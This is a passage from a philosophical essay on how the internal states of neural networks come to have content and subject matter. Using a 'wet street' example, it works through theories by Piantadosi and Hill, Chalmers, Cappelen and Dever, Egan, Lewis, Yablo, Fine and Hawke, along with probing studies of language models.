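Theories of structural correspondence still require the internal structure to match something outside. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that meaning comes mainly from how a system's internal states relate to one another. Their best example is the postage stamp. A country could print its stamps on clear glass, intelligent ants could use pheromones as stamps, and a stamp for a very large package could be bigger than a house. People know the word without having considered all these cases, so its meaning cannot come from a list of the things it refers to. Roughly, a stamp is whatever you pay for and attach to a letter to have it delivered. Because the concept is linked to payment, people knew immediately that they could buy stamps with credit cards when the cards became a form of payment.

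The same seems to be true of some scientific terms. The equation f = ma relates force, mass and acceleration to one another without defining any of them. Most people who use it could not say what force ultimately is, yet their thoughts about force still have meaning. On this view, a language model that expects people to attach stamps to letters has already learned part of what "stamp" means. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that we cannot work out what a model means from its architecture, training data or training objective, and must look at how its internal states relate to one another. They therefore disagree with the historical theories about Swampman, whose states relate to one another exactly as Davidson's did.

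One difficulty is saying which relations count toward a representation's meaning. Suppose a model always links wet pavement with rain and never with sprinklers. It might have a false belief about wet pavement, or a slightly different concept of it. Piantadosi and Hill say that concepts grow richer by degrees, as the concept of water did when people discovered that water is H₂O. That is a sensible account of learning, but it doesn't identify which of a feature's relations belong to its meaning, and we need to know that to call some of the feature's firings mistakes.

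A more serious objection is that structure alone cannot distinguish two subjects that share the same structure. Piantadosi and Hill observe that a symbol means AND only if it interacts with TRUE and FALSE in the right way. Consider a device with two inputs, each 1 or 0, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. If 1 means true, the device computes AND. If 1 means false, its output is false only when both inputs are false, so it computes OR. Its internal relations are the same either way. Adding a second device that swaps 1 and 0 does not settle which reading is right, because the second device computes negation on both.

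The natural reply is that a few connections to the outside can settle what internal states represent. If the system asserts a sentence when the output is 1 and denies it when the output is 0, then 1 means true and the device computes AND. In the street model, once we know that A is connected to rain, we also know that B is the sprinkler, C is wet pavement, and none of them concerns the kitchen. Piantadosi and Hill can accept this, since they treat reference as an optional part of a concept's role. They also cite Patel and Pavlick (2021), who found that a few examples were enough to align language models' own structure with the real one. This is a good reply, but anyone who gives it has to give up the claim that we need to look only at relations between internal states.

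Another possible reply is to accept that the two subjects share a content. Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where a different substance, XYZ, looks and behaves like water. A person on Earth and their twin could be internally alike, yet "water" refers to H₂O for one and to XYZ for the other. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that the twins nevertheless share a *narrow content*, one that depends only on their internal states, such as "the clear liquid around here". This works well for water but is less helpful for the street and the kitchen, because the description uses words like "clear" and "liquid", whose content also has to be explained.

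### Interpreting the whole system

Chalmers is more concerned with how to interpret an entire system. He proposes that researchers explain AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, which are attitudes such as belief, desire or a degree of confidence towards a proposition like *it is hot outside*. Knowing which concepts are active is not enough, because a system in which *kill* and *humans* are active might be representing *kill humans* or *don't kill humans*. Researchers also need to know whether the system believes that a war has started or wants one to start.

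Chalmers's long-term aim is a "thought log", a running list of a system's attitudes. A log for a chess program might record the goal of winning, a confidence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and the goal of making that move. A complete log may be impossible, because a system that believes *p* arguably also believes *p or q* for every *q*. Chalmers counts even a thermostat's setting as a goal, in a suitably general sense, to avoid disputes about whether machines have minds.

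The model for this project is David Lewis's "Radical Interpretation" (1974), in which we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and have to work out what he believes, desires and means. Chalmers starts instead from the computational facts about a neural network, including its weights, activations and history, and adds relevant facts about its environment.

The trouble is that the problem may have many solutions. Suppose the street model decides whether to recommend an umbrella. Let p be its confidence that it is raining, b the benefit of an umbrella in rain, and c the nuisance of carrying one otherwise. The value of recommending it is

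p·b − (1 − p)·c

If p is 0.81 and b and c are both 1, this comes to 0.81 − 0.19 = 0.62. But an interpreter could claim that the model's confidence is only 0.5, b is 1.62 and c is 0.38, which also gives 0.81 − 0.19. If we rescale the values of all the model's other options in the same way, the two interpretations always predict the same choices. The first describes a model that is fairly sure of rain, and the second describes one that considers rain and no rain equally likely but particularly dislikes people getting wet.

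Chalmers acknowledges that theories based on use often leave content indeterminate in some respects, and that theories based on information do badly with abstract concepts such as democracy. He notes that philosophers increasingly combine the two. Combining them helps in the umbrella example, because the first interpretation gains support if the relevant state occurs on days when the probability of rain is 0.81. It would gain more if the same state also determined the model's answer to a question about how likely rain was. Looking inside the system is an advantage over Donald Davidson's earlier version of radical interpretation, which allowed only evidence from behaviour.

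Coherence could rule out more of the rival interpretations. Sprevak and Fallon report an argument by Nicholas Shea that if a system is an agent, its representations must be broadly coherent and something must keep them so. We might then have to ascribe all its representations together rather than one by one, and an interpretation that made sense only of the umbrella advice would fail. But it is doubtful how far this applies to current language models. Chalmers observes that their answers to some questions change with the wording of the prompt, and he suggests that in those cases they have no stable belief.

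### Facts outside the system

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, think that researchers can't find a network's content by looking only at its computations. They imagine a woman called Lucie, whose bank rejects her mortgage application because a neural network called SmartCredit has given her a score of 550. She asks why that number is an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her the network's connections and calculations, which don't answer her question. It would help her more to know that SmartCredit's designers trained it to match the scores that human assessors had given in millions of old cases. With other training data, the same program might have learned to predict people's political affiliation.

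Cappelen and Dever defend externalism, the view that content depends partly on a system's environment, history and society. The value of a dollar bill is similar, since it depends on what people do with the bill and nobody could discover it by examining the threads. They add that existing externalist theories rely too much on facts about humans. For example, we might explain why a person's visual experience represents a snake by pointing out that snakes endangered our ancestors, but we can't explain a neural network's representations that way. Philosophers therefore need to make these theories more abstract without making them empty. As a guide, Cappelen and Dever borrow a principle of charity from Timothy Williamson, which says roughly that the better theory of content is the one that makes for more knowledge.

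Cappelen and Dever's case is stronger for a network's outputs than for its internal features. The bank and its customers treat 550 as a credit score, so it has a social role like that of a dollar bill. Lucie also asks about the number 13,483, which comes out of a neuron in the middle of the network, and nobody uses that number for anything. The outside facts that could give it content are mostly what causes it and how training shaped it, which Dretske and Millikan would also count. Cappelen and Dever allow that internal states help determine content, so their view is a reason to study training and deployment as well as activations.

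### Content as a gloss

All these views assume there is a fact about what a state represents. In a precis of her 2025 book *Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan denies that any special relation connects a mental state with what it is about. A computational theory describes a causal process as calculating a mathematical function. For example, a mechanism in early vision takes in the light intensity at each point of an image and outputs the rate at which that intensity changes. The theory also includes facts about the environment, such as that edges usually produce these changes. According to Egan, this is enough to explain how the mechanism succeeds. When scientists add that it represents an edge, they are giving a *gloss*, an informal description that lets them call some of its outputs accurate and others mistaken.

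Flies, food and small dark moving things all correlate with the same state in a frog's brain. Egan thinks the gloss a scientist gives that state depends on what the scientist wants to explain. Its content may be flies if the aim is to explain the frog's place in its environment, food if the aim is to explain its survival, or small dark moving things if the aim is to explain how its prey-catching mechanism works. If Egan is right, Neander and the consumer theorists are not disagreeing about a further fact when they argue about the toad.

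In *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, Mace and Roskies object that scientists cannot find the vehicles without assigning content first. Neuroscientists look for a signal that correlates with something they take to be its content, such as a feature of a stimulus, and then revise their views of both. Anyone who trains a probe to detect deception does the same. Sparse autoencoders depend less on assigning content first, because they produce candidate features that people label afterwards. The objection shows that ideas about content guide the search, but ideas can do that without being part of the finished theory. Mace and Roskies accept that a finished theory might be purely causal, and reply that a philosophy of science should not ignore how scientists arrive at it.

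Other critics reject the deflationary view more directly. *Decoding cognitive neuroscience* (2025), a reply to Egan, argues that some explanations in neuroscience depend on content. Ramsey (2021), in *Defending Representation Realism*, argues that deflationary views either misdescribe what scientists do or turn into ordinary realism or the denial that representations exist.

### The feature on the wet street

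Suppose that only the sprinkler has run, and the street feature fires. Is this a mistake?

If the feature is state C, and the model gives good warnings because the links between its states match the causal links in the street, the feature is about wet pavement by Williams's test, and the firing is correct. For Piantadosi and Hill, the answer depends on what the model infers next. If it infers that the ground is slippery without inferring what made it wet, the feature has the role of *wet pavement*. If it always infers that people need umbrellas and that the clouds are dark, the feature's role is closer to that of *rain*, and the firing looks like a mistake.

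Chalmers would want to know about the rest of the model before calling the firing a belief. The feature may also fire when a report contains the sentence "if the pavement is soaked, stay indoors". The model would then only be supposing that the pavement is wet, so it would not be mistaken if the pavement were dry.

Cappelen and Dever could give different answers about what a feature represents in two identical networks. Developers could train one network against a moisture sensor in the pavement and the other against a rain gauge, during a month when the sprinkler was off. The two sets of records would be the same, and every weight in the finished networks could be too. An externalist may still say that the feature is about wet pavement in the first network and about rain in the second, so firing when the sprinkler has wet the pavement is a mistake only in the second.

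Egan would let us call the firing a mistake when we are explaining why the model gave someone a useless umbrella reminder, and correct when we are explaining why it warned them about the ground. She would deny that either description gives the feature's real content.

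## Subject matter and the rules by which it carries over

If the street feature represents that the pavement is wet, whether it is also about rain depends on when one topic includes another. Philosophers have worked out several answers, mainly for sentences rather than for states of a brain or a network. A *closure principle* is a rule that extends what a statement is about. For example, one might hold that a statement is about whatever its logical consequences are about. (The phrase "semantic closure" has other uses: the logician Alfred Tarski applied it to languages that can describe the truth of their own sentences, and the theoretical biologist Howard Pattee applied it to the way an organism's genes specify the machinery that reads them.)

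### Lewis's partitions

David Lewis's *Relevant implication* (1997, first published in 1988) begins with topics that are parts of the world, such as the 17th century. Two possible worlds, or complete ways things could have been, are alike with respect to the 17th century if their 17th centuries match in every intrinsic detail, or if neither has one. This sorts all the possible worlds into groups, with each world in exactly one group. Such a sorting is a *partition*, and its groups are *cells*. For Lewis, a subject matter is a partition. Questions also give partitions. For example, the question of how many stars there are has one cell for each number.

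A statement is *wholly about* a subject matter if it has the same truth value in any two worlds that share a cell.

The wet street has four possible worlds.

| World | It rained | The sprinkler ran | The pavement is wet | Number of causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Rain only | Yes | No | Yes | 1 |
| Sprinkler only | No | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Neither | No | No | No | 0 |

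The number of causes is a subject matter with three cells, one each for zero, one and two causes. "The pavement is wet" is wholly about this subject matter, because the pavement is wet in every world with one or two causes and dry in the world with none. "It rained" is not wholly about it, because we can know that there was one cause without knowing whether it was rain.

One subject matter includes another if its partition *refines* the other, which means that it never groups together two worlds that the other separates. The number of causes includes whether the pavement is wet. The partitions for rain and for wetness are

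- rain: {both, rain only} and {sprinkler only, neither}
- wetness: {both, rain only, sprinkler only} and {neither}

"It rained" entails "The pavement is wet", because the pavement is wet in every world where it rained. But the rain partition groups *sprinkler only* with *neither*, which the wetness partition separates, and the wetness partition groups *rain only* with *sprinkler only*, which the rain partition separates. Neither partition refines the other, so neither sentence is wholly about the other's subject matter.

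The same thing happens with almost any two statements. The smallest subject matter that a statement is wholly about has two cells, the worlds where it is true and the worlds where it is false. A partition with two cells refines only itself and the trivial partition that puts every world in one cell. So if two statements could each be either true or false, the smallest subject matter of one includes that of the other only if they are true in the same worlds or one is true exactly where the other is false.

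These partitions depend on which worlds we count but, unlike mutual information, don't depend on how often anything happens. If we add a world in which it rains but a roof keeps the street dry, rain is still the usual cause of wet pavement but no longer entails it.

### Ways of being true, states and issues

"It rained or the sprinkler ran" is true in the same three worlds as "The pavement is wet", so for Lewis the two have the same subject matter. Stephen Yablo, in *Aboutness* (2014), defines a statement's subject matter more finely, by the *ways* it can be true or false. The "or" statement has two ways of being true (it rained; the sprinkler ran) and one way of being false (neither happened). Each way is still a set of worlds, but the sets can overlap. One subject matter includes another if every way in the smaller one follows from some way in the larger one.

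*Theories of Aboutness* (Hawke 2017) describes two methods of finding the ways a sentence can be true or false. The first is to look for the minimal combinations of simple facts that guarantee that the whole sentence is true, or that it is false. The second is to build up the ways for a complex sentence from the ways for its parts. Yablo wavers between the two methods, which sometimes give different results.

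Kit Fine replaces sets of worlds with *states*, which are chunks of reality that can be parts of one another and fused into larger ones. A state in which it rained and a dog barked guarantees that "It rained" is true, but the barking is irrelevant. An *exact verifier* of a statement makes it true and contains nothing irrelevant, and an *exact falsifier* makes it false and contains nothing irrelevant. For Fine, a statement's subject matter is the state formed by fusing all its exact verifiers and falsifiers.

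Hawke builds subject matters from *issues*. An issue combines a property or relation with the things it might apply to. For example, one issue pairs the pavement with the property of being wet. "Man bites dog" and "Dog bites man" involve the same relation and participants but raise different issues, because the order of the participants matters. A subject matter is a set of issues, and it includes another if it contains all of the other's issues. Negating a statement adds no issues, and joining statements with "and" or "or" combines their issues.

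Conversation gives some support to the view that "and" and "or" affect subject matter in the same way. *Truth, Topicality, and Transparency* (Hawke, Hornischer and Berto 2024) gives an example in which Ann asks whether a basic income grant is just or economical, and Bob answers that it is just and economical. Ann can hardly complain that he has changed the subject. Yablo's theory, however, distinguishes the two. "Neither happened" is a way for "It rained or the sprinkler ran" to be false, but it doesn't follow from any way for "It rained and the sprinkler ran" to be true or false.

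Hawke and colleagues leave open what topics are made of. They divide a sentence's content into two components, the set of circumstances in which it is true and its set of topics. In the simplest version, two sentences are guaranteed to have the same content only if they are logically equivalent and contain the same simple sentences. Neither component determines the other. For example, "Jane is a lawyer" and "Jane is not a lawyer" have the same topics but are never true together.

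The philosopher Nelson Goodman observed in 1961 that "Maine experiences cold winters" is also about New England, because Maine is part of it. We can't accept both this rule and its reverse, that a statement about a whole is about each of its parts, although both sound natural. Together they imply that the sentence about Maine is about the world, and therefore about Hawaii. Hawke keeps the rule from parts to wholes and rejects the reverse, so on his view "The pavement is wet" is also about the street, but a statement about the street need not be about the pavement.

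### Five closure principles

Goodman's example shows how two plausible rules can together imply that a statement is about almost everything. The principles that use logical relations are just as risky when combined. The table shows which principles hold under Lewis's partitions, Yablo's minimal ways, Fine's fused states and Hawke's issues. A principle holds if the first statement's subject matter always includes the second's.

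| Principle | Partitions | Minimal ways | Fused states | Issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A statement is about whatever its logical consequences are about | No | No | No | No |
| A conjunction is about whatever its conjuncts are about | No | Sometimes | Nearly always | Yes |
| A statement is about whatever its negation is about | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Logically equivalent statements are about the same things | Yes | Yes | No | No |
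| A statement is about whatever the statements that entail it are about | No | No | No | No |

A statement can entail another statement that is partly about something else. "It rained" entails "It rained or the bank was shut", but only the second is partly about the bank. All four theories give this result, for different reasons. On the partition theory, the two statements' partitions don't refine each other. On the theory that uses ways of being true, "The bank was shut" is a way for the second statement to be true, and neither rain nor its absence implies it. Fine's big state for the second statement includes states of the bank, and Hawke's set includes an issue about the bank. Dretske's principle that a signal carries whatever follows from the information it carries is compatible with this, because the principle concerns information, not topics.

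John Perry's 1989 theory allows subject matter to carry over to consequences. Perry held that a statement is about an object if the object is part of every situation that makes the statement true. Every situation that makes a statement true also makes its consequences true, so a statement is about every object that its consequences are about. But the theory has a serious drawback. As Hawke points out, "Either Julia Robinson is an expert in diophantine equations or Raphael Robinson is" would be about neither of them, because either one's expertise is enough to make it true.

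Lewis argued that a valid inference is never irrelevant. He defined a sense of relevance using partitions and showed that, in this sense, a premise is relevant to any conclusion it entails. In the street, for example, rain and wet pavement are connected in this way because no possible world combines rain with dry pavement. But relevance is weaker than inclusion, and a statement can be relevant to a topic without being about it.

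Lewis also needed a notion of being *partly* about something. In *Statements partly about observation*, another reprinted paper from 1988, Lewis (2012) observes that scientific theories seem to be partly about what we can observe and partly about its hidden causes. According to Hawke and colleagues, one of his suggestions was that a statement is partly about a topic if it has a part that is wholly about that topic, where its parts are the statements it entails. On this suggestion, "It rained" is partly about whether the pavement is wet, so entailment would carry partial aboutness along after all. But "It rained" also entails "It rained or it didn't", which is true on dry days. If that were a part of "It rained", "It rained" would be partly true on dry days, and it isn't.

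**From a conjunction to its conjuncts.** "It rained and the sprinkler ran" is surely about whatever "It rained" is about. But Lewis's partition for the conjunction only separates worlds where both happened from all the others. It groups worlds where it only rained with worlds where neither happened, so it doesn't refine the partition for "It rained". Yablo's theory handles this example better, because rain follows from rain and the sprinkler running, and the absence of rain is one of the ways for the conjunction to be false.

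Fine's theory has the odd result that a conjunction can lack the subject matter of one of its conjuncts. Suppose that nothing could make "2 is even" or "Every bachelor is male" false. Then nothing makes "2 is even and not every bachelor is male" true, and only what makes "Every bachelor is male" true makes it false. The conjunction would have the subject matter of "Every bachelor is male" and would not be about the number 2. Fine could avoid this by allowing impossible states to make necessary truths false. But Hawke and colleagues reply that he would then need a separate rule about which states are possible to recover the conditions under which statements are true.

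A conjunction might also be about something that neither conjunct is about. For example, "The Greeks want to call their country Macedonia, and the Macedonians want to call theirs Macedonia" seems to be about a conflict, though neither half mentions one. Hawke and colleagues answer that the two halves have the same effect as separate sentences, so "and" isn't responsible. We infer the conflict from the two halves together. This is a good reply, and it means that a statement's topic doesn't include everything we would naturally infer from the statement.

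**From a statement to its negation.** A statement and its negation have the same subject matter. "It rained" and "It didn't rain" give opposite answers to the same question. For Lewis, both divide possible worlds into the same two cells. For Yablo, negation only swaps the ways of being true with the ways of being false. The rule would fail for Fine if he counted only verifiers, because rain verifies one statement and the absence of rain verifies the other.

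Suppose someone asks who won the 2018 Nobel prize in literature. "Patti Smith did" answers the question, even if falsely, while "Patti Smith did not" doesn't seem to address it. Hawke and colleagues reply that the second answer is on topic but unhelpful, because it leaves so many candidates. If Ann has just said that Patti Smith won, "Patti Smith did not" is the right response.

The negation rule makes the consequence rule even harder to accept. If A entails B, then not-B entails not-A. The consequence rule would then make not-B about whatever not-A is about, and the negation rule would make B about whatever A is about. For example, "Ann is a lawyer" would be about Bob, because it follows from "Ann is a lawyer and Bob is a lawyer".

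Theories differ on whether logically equivalent statements share a subject matter. "It rained" is true in the same worlds as "It rained, and the bank was shut or not shut", but only the second mentions the bank. Lewis's theory and the minimal version of Yablo's give both statements the same subject matter. The version of Yablo's theory that builds a sentence's ways of being true from its parts distinguishes them, because it counts rain with the bank shut and rain with the bank not shut as two ways for the second statement to be true.

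Hawke takes from Perry an argument for distinguishing "Tully fell out of bed" from "Tully fell out of bed and 2 is even". If Caesar brought it about that Tully fell out of bed, it doesn't follow that he brought it about that Tully fell out of bed and 2 is even. A difference in topic would explain this, though it may not be the only explanation. Hawke and colleagues don't rely on necessary truths like "2 is even", because an opponent who allows circumstances smaller than a whole world can say that the two statements are true in different circumstances.

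Their better argument combines two of the principles. "It rained" is equivalent to "It rained, and it rained or the bank was shut". If equivalent statements share a subject matter and a conjunction is about whatever its conjuncts are about, then "It rained" is about the bank. The same reasoning applies to any statement and its consequences, so the two principles together imply the consequence rule. Anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. Lewis rejects the rule for conjunctions. Yablo's minimal version seemed to keep that rule, but the rule fails there for this conjunction. Fine and Hawke reject the rule for equivalents, which seems the smaller loss.

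The underlying disagreement predates the theory of topics and extends beyond it. At a debate in Oxford in March 2026, Fine and Williamson (2026) discussed the view that two facts are the same if they obtain in the same possible worlds. Even if this is true of facts, it may not be true of topics, since two sentences could describe the same fact but raise different issues.

All four theories reject the rule that a sentence shares the subject matter of anything that entails it. That rule would make "The pavement is wet" about rain, because rain entails it. But it would also make "It rained" about the bank, because "It rained" follows from "It rained and the bank was shut".

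Some consequences are nevertheless about what entails them. "It rained or the sprinkler ran" follows from "It rained", and for Hawke and Fine it is partly about rain because rain is one of the topics it combines. It is also partly about rain under Yablo's definition of inclusion, because rain follows from rain, and the absence of rain follows from there being neither rain nor a running sprinkler. "The pavement is wet" is not about rain, if we treat it as a simple statement whose only subject is whether the pavement is wet.

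So in the street example it matters which of the two contents the feature has, even though they are always true together. If the feature represents that it rained or the sprinkler ran, it is partly about rain on three of the four theories, but if it represents that the pavement is wet, it isn't about rain on any of them.

### Yablo's restricted closure

We count some of a statement's consequences as part of its content. In an example from Hawke and colleagues, someone who knows that Jane is an experienced fisherman and an actuary must also know that she is a fisherman. By contrast, a small child may know that there are exactly two apples in a hamper without knowing that there are fewer than a googol (1 followed by 100 zeros).

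Yablo explains the difference with a restricted rule, that anyone who knows a statement also knows its parts. One statement is *part* of another if it follows from the other and adds no new subject matter. "It rained or the bank was shut" follows from "It rained" but isn't part of it, because it introduces the bank. The restriction is useful for working out which further *contents* come with a given content. As a rule about topics it would be trivial, since a consequence that adds no new subject matter concerns nothing new. If a state represents that it rained heavily, it seems thereby to represent that it rained. It may or may not also represent that the pavement is wet, even if heavy rain guarantees wet pavement.

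The rule needs a careful definition of new subject matter. "Jane is or is not an actuary" shouldn't count as part of "Jane is an actuary", even though it follows from it and seems to have the same topic, for the same reason that "It rained or it didn't" isn't part of "It rained". Yablo can exclude it by requiring each way for the part to be true to follow from some way for the whole to be true. "Jane is or is not an actuary" can be true because Jane is not an actuary, and that doesn't follow from her being one. Fine has a similar test that uses verifiers, the states that make a sentence true. Every verifier of the whole must contain a verifier of the part, and every verifier of the part must be contained in a verifier of the whole.

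Restricting closure can also go too far. Hawke (2017), in *The Problem of Epistemic Relevance*, agrees that knowledge doesn't extend to every consequence, but asks that any restriction be explicit and leave room for mathematical inquiry. The second requirement is reasonable because a proof can reach a conclusion about something not mentioned in its premises. Hawke casts doubt on Yablo's restriction and defends his own.

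The rule would also shorten the thought log that Chalmers proposes for AI systems. If a system that believes p thereby believes only the parts of p, its log can leave out "p or q" whenever q introduces a new topic.

Fine criticised the definition of inclusion and the idea that a way is a set of worlds. Yablo had at one point also required every way in the larger subject matter to imply some way in the smaller. Under that requirement, the subject matter of "It rained or the sprinkler ran" would no longer include that of "It rained", because the sprinkler's running implies neither that it rained nor that it didn't. Fine thinks Yablo should drop the requirement. This seems right, since a statement that mentions rain as one of two possibilities is surely partly about rain.

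The dispute about sets of worlds is harder to settle. If the state that makes "Jones is Jones" true is a set of worlds, it is the set of all worlds, and adding it to another state changes nothing. "It rained and Jones is Jones" then has the same subject matter as "It rained", even if we build up the ways it can be true from its parts. Fine treats states as basic and understands them through the conditions they satisfy, so he can give Jones's identity with himself its own state. Yablo's *Reply to Fine on Aboutness* (2017) defends sets of worlds and questions some of the apparent advantages of Fine's states.

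Fine's approach has a drawback that supports Yablo's caution. The fusion of everything that would make "Jane is a lawyer" true and everything that would make it false is an impossible state, in which Jane both is and isn't a lawyer. Hawke finds it hard to believe that an ordinary remark about Jane's job is about such a state. Yablo's sets of worlds seem to be enough for contents like those in the street example, which could each be true or false. Fine's extra distinctions matter mainly for logic and mathematics.

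### From sentences to network states

A sentence has words in a definite order, so we can usually see whether it contains "or". Neural network states have no agreed syntax, so we can't apply these rules to them without further assumptions.

We have to assume that the state already has content that can be true or false. Theories of information, use and structure are supposed to explain why it has that content. If Egan is right that content is only a gloss, subject matter is part of the gloss too.

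We also have to specify the range of worlds. A researcher who tests the street model only on reports from the four kinds of day will find that the pavement is wet whenever it rains. This regularity holds in the test data, but a covered street could stay dry in the rain. Two conditions that always hold or fail together in the data can still differ in subject matter on all four theories, since one may hold without the other in some world that the data leave out.

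The most difficult assumption is about how contents are built up. Lewis's theory requires only the worlds in which a state's content is true, so it is the easiest to apply to networks, but it is also the one that fails for conjunctions. Hawke's theory requires knowing which contents are simple and which combine others. Suppose the feature receives input from a state that represents rain and another that represents the sprinkler, and fires if either is active. We could describe its content as *it rained or the sprinkler ran*, which is partly about rain, or as the simple content *the pavement is wet*, which isn't. Both descriptions fit the same weights. If the feature also fires when a report says only that the pavement was soaked, and neither of the other states is active, the simple content becomes more plausible. But to conclude this, we have to assume that how a state is computed is evidence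 about the structure of its content.

If Hawke's theory is right, a researcher could know what a state is about while still unsure of its logical structure, and so before knowing what it represents about that subject. Take the device that computes AND or OR depending on whether 1 means true or false, and suppose one input is about rain and the other about the sprinkler. On Hawke's theory, the output has the same subject matter on both readings, because "and" and "or" combine the subject matters of their parts in the same way. Lewis's theory gives a different partition for each reading. AND separates the worlds where both inputs are true from all the others, while OR separates the worlds where neither is true.

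## Whether tracking the consequences of a concept is being about it

Researchers often use a concept's effects to look for it inside a network. They may label a direction "harmful" because it is active on requests that a model refuses, or look for a force law in a model trained only on the resulting orbits. The wet-street feature is a simple case because it tracks wet pavement, which rain usually causes. "Consequences" here means causal effects, including effects on a model's own behaviour.

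### Which way the information runs

Suppose the street model also has a rain feature, which fires exactly when it rains. When the rain feature fires, the pavement is certainly wet, so in Dretske's strict sense the feature carries the information that the pavement is wet. When the wet-pavement feature fires, the probability of rain is only 0.81, so it does not carry the information that it rained. In this strict sense, a feature that tracks a cause carries information about any effect the cause guarantees, but a feature that tracks an effect carries information about the cause only if nothing else produces the effect. If the owner removed the sprinkler, the wet-pavement feature would carry the information that it rained, without any change in the model.

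Mutual information hides this difference because it is symmetric. The rain feature carries 0.62 bits about wet pavement, and the wet-pavement feature carries the same amount about rain. However, the pavement may be wet when the rain feature is inactive, while there may be no rain when the wet-pavement feature is active.

Accuracy hides the difference too. Suppose a researcher answers "it rained" whenever the wet-pavement feature fires. The answer is wrong only on days when the sprinkler runs without rain. If the sprinkler runs with probability s,

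accuracy = 1 − 0.7s

When s is 0.1, the researcher is right on 93% of days. Someone who used the rain feature to tell whether the pavement was wet would be right on the same days.

If the sprinkler runs half the time, the researcher is right on only 65% of days, while always answering "no rain" would be right on 70%. Training a new probe on the feature would not help, because the probability of rain when the feature fires is now only 0.46, so the best guess is "no rain" whether it fires or not. The feature still tracks wet pavement perfectly. The original 93% accuracy depended on the sprinkler running rarely.

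### The case for saying yes

All detection works through effects. A thermometer responds to temperature through the expansion of a liquid, and a doctor recognises measles by the rash. People see rain only because light from it reaches their eyes. If a state that responds to a thing's effects could never be about the thing itself, nobody could think about anything beyond their own sense organs.

The case is stronger when a state tracks several unrelated effects. Suppose a feature fires only when a report implies wet pavement, full gutters and open umbrellas. Rain always produces all three, and each also has one other cause, which operates independently on 10% of days. Without rain, all three occur together with a probability of 0.1³, or 0.001. The probability of rain when the feature fires is then

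0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.001) = 0.998

Even if each of the other causes were present on half of all days, inferring rain from this feature would be right on 91% of days, compared with 65% for wet pavement alone. Rain explains why the three things the feature tracks go together, and it is hard to think of a better candidate for what the feature is about, though we could still say that it is about a list of those three things.

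A weather front is also a common cause of all three, because it brings the rain. But the feature doesn't activate when a front passes without rain, which favours rain as the thing it is about. If the feature also responded to a falling barometer, the front would be the better candidate.

### The case for saying no

The wet-pavement feature tracks a single effect of rain, and it could plausibly be about wet pavement itself. If tracking an effect were enough for being about its cause, the feature would be about rain, the clouds, the evaporation that formed them and the sun. With so many contents, we could no longer say which firings were mistakes.

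A thermometer tracks temperature through one of its effects, the length of a column of liquid. Its reading is about temperature rather than length because people designed it to measure temperature and use it for that. So a state that tracks effects can be about their cause, but only if something besides the tracking singles out the cause.

Tracking an effect is enough for being about its cause only on the crude view that any mutual information suffices. The other views require something more, and they differ on what. On the strict information view, the effect must have no other causes. Of these views, the use view is the most favourable to the answer yes, because the later layers' success may depend on the cause. On the rest, the answer depends on the model's inferences, its training or the researcher's purpose.

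Structural correspondence raises its own difficulty. In a network that detects rain, the states for wet pavement and full gutters switch on the state for rain, but in the street, rain causes the wet pavement and full gutters. If we match "switches on" with "causes", the rain state corresponds to an effect of wet pavement and full gutters rather than to their cause. To avoid this, a defender of the structural view would have to match "switches on" with something like "is evidence for".

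### Three tests

This suggests three tests for whether a state is about a concept or only about one of its consequences.

One test is to find cases where either the concept or its consequence occurs without the other, and see which one the state tracks. With rain and wet pavement, these would be a day when only the sprinkler runs and a day when it rains but the pavement is covered. The wet-pavement feature activates on the first day but not the second.

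Another is to *hold the consequence fixed* and see whether the state still varies with the concept. A researcher would look only at days with wet pavement, and compare the feature's activation on rainy days with its activation on days when only the sprinkler ran. In symbols, the question is whether

I(R; A | W) > 0

where R is rain, A is the strength of the activation and W is whether the pavement is wet. This can reveal something that breaking the link misses. If the activation is 1.0 for the sprinkler and 1.4 for rain, and the threshold for firing is 0.5, the feature fires on both kinds of day but still carries information about rain.

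That extra information may be a by-product that the model never uses. Goldstein and Levinstein describe this possibility for the model that learned Othello from lists of moves. A probe might recover the list of moves from the activations and compute the board from it, using rules the probe learned during its own training. The probe would then succeed even if the model did not represent the board.

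The remaining test is therefore to *explain the success* of whatever uses the state, and see whether it succeeds because of the concept or because of the consequence. This test comes from the use view, so a philosopher who rejects that view will give it less weight. There is much less left to dispute when all three tests agree, but they can disagree. In a model that only gives umbrella advice, the all-or-nothing wet-pavement feature follows wetness when the link between rain and wetness breaks, and it doesn't vary with rain once wetness is fixed. Those two tests favor wetness, but the advice works because of rain.

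### Described actions and their results

When a character in a story takes a key out of a chest that held nothing else, the chest is then empty, even if this is never stated. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, tested whether the language models BART and T5 track such consequences. They used descriptions of people pouring, mixing and draining coloured liquids in beakers, and transcripts of a text adventure game. They then used a linear probe to try to recover the situation at the end of each text.

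For T5, the probe got 75.5% of the beakers completely right, while guessing that nothing had changed since the start would have been right for 62.7%. In the game, the probe was right for 96.9% of objects and pairs of objects, compared with 74.1% for the same guess. It recovered complete situations much less often, 14.3% of them for the beakers and 53.8% for the game. Guessing that nothing has changed is a good baseline because a probe can only beat it by getting some of the results of actions right.

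Li and colleagues also wrote two texts about the same beakers, one ending with somebody draining the first beaker and the other with somebody draining the second. In the model's encoding of the first text, they replaced the part for the second beaker with the corresponding part from the other text's encoding. After this swap, T5's next instruction was compatible with both beakers being empty 75.4% of the time, up from 37.9% and 29.1% for the two original texts. For BART, the figure was 57.7%, up from 20.4% and 16.1%.

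The transplanted encoding might represent an empty beaker, or it might represent the draining, since somebody had just drained the beaker in every case. Either would explain why the model stops suggesting that people pour from the beaker. Testing a beaker that somebody drained and then refilled could distinguish the two. The probe results are better evidence that the encoding represents the beaker's contents, since they cover more varied histories.

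### Harmfulness and refusal

Chat models refuse requests as a result of registering that they are harmful. The direction that Arditi and colleagues removed in 2024 could have been about either harm or refusal, because the models mostly refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones. To break this link, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected harmful requests that models accepted and harmless ones that they refused, such as a question about how to "strangle" options (a trading strategy) to make money. They used three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

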